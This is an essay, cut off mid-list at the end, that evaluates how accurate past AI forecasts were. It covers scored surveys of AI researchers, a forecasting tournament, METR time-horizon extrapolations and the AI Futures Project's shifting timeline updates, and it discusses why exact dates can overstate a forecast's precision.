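In a 1965 book on automation, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. The forecast was wrong, since no machine in 1985 could do the work of a plumber or a lawyer. Simon was predicting what machines could do, not how many jobs employers would automate, so the fact that people still had jobs in 1985 would not have been enough to refute him. He gave no probability, and his standard includes physical work, which makes it about as demanding as full automation of labor.

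Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in a 1967 textbook that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The forecast failed whether a generation means 25 years (1992) or 30 (1997). In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. The quotation shows what the public heard about AI in 1970, but it is weak evidence of what Minsky believed, especially as he had allowed a generation three years earlier.

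Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten, a period that ended in the autumn of 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this forecast as "Radiologists obsolete" and marks it as missed. Hinton's own claim was about performance, and "do better" could mean that an AI reads one type of scan more accurately than a radiologist, or that it does the whole job, including advising other doctors and carrying out procedures. His advice about training only makes sense if he meant the whole job, and by that standard the five-year forecast failed.

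In 2024, Musk said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year. jessicata judged this mostly false, but found it hard to evaluate because AI abilities are so uneven. AI Forecast Ledger also marks it as missed. In 2025, Musk forecast digital superintelligence by the end of 2026, defining it as "smarter than any human at anything". This definition is ambiguous, so Musk could claim success and a critic could claim failure on the same evidence. Chess programs met it in the 1990s if "anything" means at least one thing, but if it means everything, the AI would have to beat the best human at every task, including those that most people find easy.

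Other recent forecasts failed within months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. jessicata marked this false, though readers disagreed over whether he meant lines of code or economically useful code. Another forecaster expected AI to score 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%. jessicata notes that most of the evaluated forecasts about 2025 were too optimistic about AI, but also that people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to expect rapid progress.

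### Why lists of failed forecasts lean one way

By September 2026, the website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its eleven forecasts. The forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was right, and the other four were too early. The website picks what it calls the "loudest" predictions, so its 80% failure rate doesn't represent AI forecasters in general.

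Even in a list of every forecast, the failures known so far would lean toward dates that were too early. Suppose that some level of AI will arrive in 2040, and that 41 people each name a different year from 2020 to 2060. Twenty dates are too early, twenty are too late and one is right, so the errors balance. A critic who checks at the end of 2026 finds seven failed forecasts, those for 2020 to 2026, all too early. By the end of 2039 there are twenty failures, again all too early. The twenty late forecasts cannot be shown to be wrong until the AI arrives in 2040.

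A forecast that is too early is shown wrong when its date passes, but one that is too late can't be shown wrong until the event happens. Statisticians call such late forecasts "censored" because the study ends before their outcome is known. This is why all fifteen failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection gave dates that were too early. A prediction that the event will never happen is the safest, because no amount of waiting can refute it.

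Checking forecasts soon after they are made reverses the bias. Suppose forecasters in 2022 give dates for many milestones, none earlier than 2024. A researcher who checks in 2023 can find forecasts that were too late, because the milestones have already arrived, but can't yet find any that were too early, because none of the dates have passed.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts' 2016 survey allows a fairer test, because it asked about 32 narrow milestones, many of them only a few years ahead. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey had asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Outsiders cannot observe this, so Levermore counted a task as feasible by a given date if a laboratory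 had publicly done it within a year after that date, which left five and a half years of forecasts to score. The table sorts the milestones by their chance of becoming feasible in that period, according to the median answers. The last column is based on Levermore's verdict on each milestone.

| Chance of being feasible after 5.5 years | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
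| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

Levermore estimated that the researchers expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be feasible, and he judged that ten were. To calculate a Brier score, he rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually down. The six milestones that were forecast at 10% and reached contribute 0.81 each, the eighteen forecast at 10% and not reached contribute 0.01 each, the seven forecast at 50% contribute 0.25 each, and the one forecast at 90% contributes 0.01. The total is 6.8, or 0.21 per milestone.

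The score of 0.21 is slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Someone who knew that ten of the 32 milestones would be reached, but not which ones, could also have scored 0.21 by giving each a 31% chance. The researchers did have some idea of which tasks were easier, since shuffling their forecasts among the milestones at random gives a worse average score of about 0.27 by the same method (Levermore tried one shuffle and got 0.31). But the three coarse probabilities canceled most of this advantage. Levermore thinks the rounding and another shortcut in his method made the score 5% to 10% worse than it should be.

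To test for a bias in timing, Levermore stretched and shortened all the waiting times:

| Change to the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| Shortened by a factor of 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Shortened by a factor of 1.5 | 0.29 |

The original forecasts did best, so the researchers were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall. Alexander graded the forecasts separately and reached the same conclusion, finding that six milestones were forecast too early and six too late. Only one milestone, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% limits. But errors in different fields canceled out. According to Levermore, AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding and more slowly in games and robotics.

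The scores depend on a few judgments. Levermore raised the Brier score he first published from 0.19 to 0.21 after reconsidering two milestones, StarCraft and explaining moves in a game, according to a note on Rethink Priorities' version of the post. The answers were also coarse, with the median time to a 50% chance being exactly ten years for fifteen of the 32 milestones. AI had reached six of those fifteen by early 2023, and the ten years for the other nine ended in 2026.

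The 2022 survey did much worse. When Alexander checked it in 2023, nine milestones had arrived before the researchers' median date and none after it. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. The count of nine to zero exaggerates the bias, because the earliest median date in the survey was 2024, so no milestone could yet have arrived late. Still, some of the errors were large. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and met five milestones that the researchers had put four to ten years away. They also expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2027, but Alexander's judges thought it had reached that level in 2019.

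The researchers predicted similar waits in both years, so the 2016 forecasts may have done well partly by luck. Habitually saying "ten years" for tasks of medium difficulty works well if such tasks happen to take about that long, but fails when AI improves faster.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions a year or so ahead. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and four of those were about AI benchmarks or contests. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

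| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The four questions are a small sample, and they are related because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. But the participants were not cautious about technology in general, since they were too optimistic about clean energy. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

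Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. For forecasts of two or three years, a reader can therefore do about as well by extending the current trend as by consulting one expert.

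The tournament's dates for advanced AI remain untested. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a median of 2060 for superforecasters, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and a median of 2046 for the nine AI experts who answered, with a range from 2029 to 2100. To count as advanced AI, a system would have to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and learn a difficult Atari game in 100 hours or less.

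### Todd's review of recent forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed forecasts of AI progress for the eighteen months to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Several of his figures come from forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he joined in August 2025. The panel collects monthly forecasts from 339 people in industry, academia and policy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

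One of the measures in the review is the 80% time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then has the model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

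*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model with *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 1 would succeed on half of the tasks that take a person twelve hours and on 1 ÷ (1 + 3/12) = 80% of those that take three hours, so its 80% time horizon is three hours. The model itself might finish a three-hour task in ten minutes, because the horizon measures how long tasks take a person. It also wouldn't necessarily succeed at 80% of all three-hour jobs, since many jobs are less clearly defined than METR's tasks.

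The other measures include FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. Annualized revenue is a company's current rate of revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Measure and target date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
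| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd says his two benchmark forecasts were higher than most, so the typical panelist was even further off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* independently supports the FrontierMath result, putting the best score at the end of 2025 at 40.7%. The figures for AI-assisted work are less reliable. The panel's paper describes its forecast of 18% of US work hours by 2030 as about four times the current level, which implies a current level of roughly 4.5%. But an announcement by the institute, which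 jessicata quotes, gives a rise from 2% to 18%. If the starting level is that uncertain, the gap between 4% and 5.7% is little evidence of anyone's forecasting skill.

The timing of the review also makes forecasts that were too low easier to identify than ones that were too high. Four of the five forecasts in the table are for the end of 2026, and Todd scored them in October. Results can exceed a low forecast at any time, but nobody can confirm that a forecast was too high until the year is over. Todd suspects that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies was too high, but it was still open when he wrote. Waiting until the end of the year would not vindicate the benchmark forecasts, because a record score cannot fall and results had passed some of them a year early.

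A survey by the website AI Digest avoids the problem, because all its questions were about the end of 2025 and Epoch AI analyzed them afterwards. The 421 participants gave these median forecasts about a year ahead:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
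| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, three were too low and two were too high. That is a much milder bias than Todd describes, but these participants were unusually optimistic about AI progress. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 in 2025, while many had assumed a factor of two or three.

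Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether that would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%. After a score of 4%, adding two points each period gives forecasts of 6%, 8% and 10%, while doubling gives 8%, 16% and 32%. The doubling has to slow down as the score approaches 100%.

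His ranking of the groups partly agrees with the tournament, where superforecasters also gave the AI results lower probabilities than experts did. But the ranking does not hold for every question. Experts, superforecasters and the public on the panel gave similar forecasts of whether AI would help to solve a famous mathematics problem.

The accuracy of company leaders' forecasts is the least certain. Todd's rule is that whatever they predicted for six months ahead happened in six to eighteen months, so the true wait was up to three times as long as the forecast. If the same factor applied to a leader who said "five years" in 2026, the date could be anywhere from 2031 to 2041. Todd does not test the rule on long forecasts, and no one can yet, because most of the leaders' dates for AGI have not arrived.

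### A Millennium Prize problem, thirty years early?

The largest recent forecasting error concerns mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, and by early 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd, a round thirty years after the survey. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part, Portfolio reports, so the median may not represent the field.

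Other forecasters expected a solution sooner, though their questions differed:

| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of about 2054 |
| Experts on the institute's panel, 2025 | AI solves one or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| 17 Metaculus users, by June 2026 | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 |
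| Aidan McLau, 2024 | One of OpenAI's o-series models solves one in 2025 | 60% |

The third row comes from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) and the fourth from jessicata's collection. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that mathematicians had already been trading rumors about the proof's origins, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that the proof seems to qualify for the prize for solving the problem, but only through a controversial loophole.

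The proof has passed a computer check, but mathematicians have not fully verified it. OpenAI published it with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check each logical step. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code describes a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Todd expects that formal validation could take several years.

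On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step is valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. Lean only confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, so someone also has to check that this statement matches the original problem. Nobody outside the two teams had reported doing this check for either proof, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, though one Oxford mathematician was 98%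 or 99% sure that the Riemann proof was correct.

If OpenAI's proof is correct, the 2054 median was about 28 years too late, though the researchers presumably gave some chance to earlier years. If they thought a solution was equally likely in each year the problem remained unsolved, a 50% chance within 30 years would imply about a 4% chance within the first 21 months. The 2016 survey asked about a related milestone, when AI would prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. The median answers were ten years for a 10% chance and 50 years for a 50% chance. AI therefore seems to have reached that milestone close to the 10% date and 40 years before the 50% date.

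McLau's forecast shows how a list of failed forecasts can mislead. His deadline passed on 31 December 2025, and jessicata marked his forecast as false. Nobody could yet say that the researchers were wrong. Eight months later, OpenAI announced its proof. If the proof is correct and the type of model doesn't matter, McLau missed by eight months and the typical researcher by 28 years.

### Why benchmark forecasts don't validate a superintelligence date

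Correctly predicting benchmark scores shows some understanding of AI progress. To turn those predictions into a date for superintelligence, a forecaster also has to know what score, on which tasks, would amount to superintelligence, and this can't be learned from benchmark results. RE-Bench, for example, tests research skills on seven well-defined problems with quick feedback, whereas Epoch AI points out that real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A high score on RE-Bench therefore doesn't mean that AI can do the research by itself.

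People who agree about benchmark results can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. They disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress toward human-level AI. In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later, so the 2025 results don't favor either group's dates.

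A correct benchmark forecast may be only weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. Suppose a reader thinks it is equally likely to arrive around 2030 or around 2050. Suppose also that high benchmark scores in 2026 have a 90% chance if the date is 2030 and a 75% chance if it is 2050, because AI could master tests long before it masters everything else. Seeing high scores should then raise the reader's probability for 2030 from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.75), or about 55%. These probabilities are invented, but high scores can strongly favor one date only if they would be much less likely under the other.

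The mathematical results raise the same difficulty, although they are much harder to dismiss than a test score because nobody had the answers in advance. Understanding AI suggests that the ability behind these results may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle with a task such as planning a wedding. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by 2026, even though many of them underestimated the technology.

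A good short-term record also doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. Those estimates concern catastrophes rather than dates. A more direct test will come in 2030, when the tournament resolves its question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five of the experts answered.

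## Forecasts that name an exact year or month

Most forecasts as exact as "mid-2028" come from models that extend a trend until it reaches some threshold. These models give an exact date however uncertain the trend and the threshold are, so the exactness is weak evidence that the forecaster knows more than one who says "around 2030". A better test is to change the inputs and see how far the date moves.

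### From a time horizon to a date

Many of these models use METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait until it grows from *h* hours to *H* hours is:

*wait* = *d* × log₂(*H* ÷ *h*)

In March 2026, METR tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. From 16 hours, it would take about 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours and about 7 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

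The doubling time depends on the period and the person estimating it. METR (2026) found 89 days for the period since 2024. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo used four months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found about seven months for the period since 2019, close to the 207 days in the last row of this table:

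| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months, January 2027 | 20 months, November 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months, May 2027 | 28 months, July 2028 |
| 207 days | 23 months, February 2028 | 47 months, February 2030 |

The fastest and slowest dates are 13 months apart for the working month and 27 months apart for the working year. An error in the doubling time adds up with each doubling, so it affects distant targets more.

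The starting point is also doubtful. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. Every date in the table therefore comes from extending the trend beyond the range METR trusted.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a set of longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These results allow a rough check of the table. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, when the horizon should have reached about 61 hours if it doubled every 89 days, 43 hours if it doubled every four months, and 28 hours if it doubled every 207 days. A working week is about 40 hours, so the four-month projection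 was the closest.

The check is loose, because METR had changed the tasks and the 16 hours in March was only a lower limit. It also covers less than six months, while the forecast for a working year covers two years or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the new results in the METR post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they warn in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

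### Uncertainty in the measurements

METR estimates how long each task takes a person, usually by averaging the times of people who succeeded, and treats this figure as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in these human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months if the horizon doubles every four months. A forecast date therefore depends on both the speed of the trend, which is better established, and its current level, which is less certain.

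Doublings may not all be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length made almost no difference to how hard it was for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly casts doubt on doubling times estimated from data that include older models, whose horizons passed through the easy range.

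The type of task makes a larger difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. If the time horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach month-long tasks of the easily checked kind about 17 months earlier than METR's trend implies, and month-long tasks inside AI companies four to six months later. The forecast "AI will do a month of work by May 2027" could therefore be wrong by almost a year and a half for a particular kind of work, even if the trend continues exactly.

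In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's data on its own work, where the 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released equally detailed figures, so his results may not apply to a company whose AI is improving faster.

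### *AI 2027* and the dates that followed

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how a fictional company automates all its coding and then develops superintelligence during 2027. In November 2025, they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Kokotajlo's median was therefore roughly 2027 when they started, but had moved somewhat later by publication, when 2027 was his most likely single year.

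The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since forecast several different events:

- An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
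- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The table shows how the medians for the two earlier milestones moved:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the turn of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before the November 2026 update | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
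| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

None of these dates is for superintelligence. At the end of 2025, the group's model put that in 2034. Comparing 2034 with Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date for an automated coder would make it look as if he had moved his forecast about six years earlier, but his automated coder date had moved by about a year and a half.

In the April update, Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time for METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That single judgment about one model brought the date forward by about six months, since dividing the target by three removes 1.6 doublings of four months each. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)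 compared his own dates with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected himself after looking at his numbers again and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

In February 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, events that take twelve months in the scenario would take about eighteen. The path from full coding automation to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or later if growth in computing power and staff slowed.

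By August, the estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which quantities the group included and how it averaged them. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, calculated that 75% would mean an automated coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo added that 60% would mean early 2028. They also admitted that the scenario's chapter on mid-2026 was "more of a miss". In that chapter, China's government merges the country's AI projects, which is specific enough to check easily, and they knew of no sign that this had happened.

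### Round inputs to an exact date

The August update also introduced a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The forecast date, counted from mid-August 2026, is May 2028.

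The AI Futures Project mentions other values for each of these inputs. Changing one at a time gives these dates:

| Input changed | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from adjusted staff surveys | November 2027 |
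| Uplift of 32 needed, the full model's median | September 2028 |

The dates span more than two and a half years, mostly because nobody knows how much AI speeds up engineers today. Staff may overestimate their own speedup. METR's study found a speedup between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

Kokotajlo's inputs of 2, 5 and 20 are all among the round numbers that dominate the AI Impacts survey answers. His colleague Brendan Halstead also used round numbers to limit the time between an automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI, choosing at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. Both forecasters round their inputs before the calculation, so the final date doesn't look round.

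Three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, gave similar dates for an automated coder. This agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, since he had guessed the inputs before seeing the results. But it is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs for it.

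The authors adjust the model's results using their own judgment. Halstead thought its probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, when the group's earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he preferred 2030.

### The November 2026 update

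On 5 November, METR reported on an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, or 1.4 to 2.4 times as fast using the ends of the interval.

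Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast for the superhuman AI researcher to 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their fastest set of forecasts had put the probability of so large a speedup by November below 4%. They concluded that their model was wrong but could not yet say why, although one surprise of that size doesn't prove a model wrong.

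Their methods still gave different months for a superhuman AI researcher. Extrapolating the recent growth in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating the productivity growth that Anthropic's staff reported gave mid-2028. The earliest median, February 2027, came from running the existing model and keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by the right amount. If the model gave this a 4% chance, only 400 of 10,000 simulations would remain, so the February forecast depends on how the model behaves in cases to which it assigned a very low probability. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later.

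Outsiders could not check much of the evidence because Anthropic had removed the most important data from METR's report as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 had named 2031, agreed with the direction of the revision, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He pointed out that small changes in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can shift the date dramatically.

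The update is mostly about AI researchers and gives no median for superintelligence. One simple model it cites, by Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can drive runaway improvement through better software alone. Someone who doubts that this condition holds could accept the 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher and still expect superintelligence much later.

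### Biological anchors

An older model gave a much wider range of dates. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She compared the computation needed for training with several biological quantities, ranging from the roughly 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs while growing up to the roughly 10⁴¹ that all animal brains performed over the course of evolution.

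These two estimates are 56 doublings apart, so the date depended heavily on how much weight Cotra gave to each comparison. She also had to forecast the price of computing, improvements in algorithms and how much companies would be willing to spend. Her median was near 2050, but in 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI would have a transformative effect once it could automate research.

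Both medians are round, though Cotra could easily have taken a month from her model. Her forecast moved by ten years over a two-year period, so naming a month would have added nothing useful. She now works at METR, and in November 2026 she said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing what the evidence suggests at face value, not giving a new median.

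### Is a calculated date worth having?

The main argument for calculating a date is that other people can check and correct the assumptions. A critic who thinks a four-month doubling time is too short can put in seven months and see how the date changes. The AI Futures Project could also tell how badly its model had failed in November, because the model had already assigned a probability to what happened. If a forecaster who gave no reasons for "around 2030" reacts to the same news by saying "around 2028", nobody can tell which belief was wrong or whether the change was large enough.

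Exact dates are also useful for comparing two runs of the same model. If both runs share an error, such as an overestimate of present uplift, much of it may cancel when you subtract one date from the other. The difference between the dates, such as "eighteen months earlier than in December", can therefore be more reliable than either date.

The objection is that the date is more precise than the inputs justify. The median dates for an automated coder moved by one and a half to two years in about three months, and reasonable changes to one input of the uplift model move its date by a similar amount. "Mid-2028" therefore cannot mean that the authors had good reason to prefer that date to the end of 2029. A model may also do little more than turn its authors' beliefs into numbers, and then anyone who rejects the assumptions has no reason to accept the date.

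This matters more because people seem to respond to the extra precision. Charles Zhang and Norbert Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that when a speaker gave an estimate in smaller units, such as days instead of a year, people considered it more accurate and expected the true value to fall within a narrower range. The effect disappeared when people had reason to doubt that the speaker was trying to be informative and truthful.

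Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Show Me the Numbers* (2014) that people judged someone who gave an exact estimate to be more confident in it than someone who gave a round one. If readers treat AI forecasts the same way, "February 2027" will sound more certain than "2027 or 2028", even when the month is only the median result of one method whose authors have warned that the modeling may contain errors.

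## Does a round date mean an unreliable forecast?

A reader who notices how often AI forecasts name 2030, 2035 or 2050 might reason like this:

1. People who know more about a subject give finer answers.
2. AI experts give round dates.
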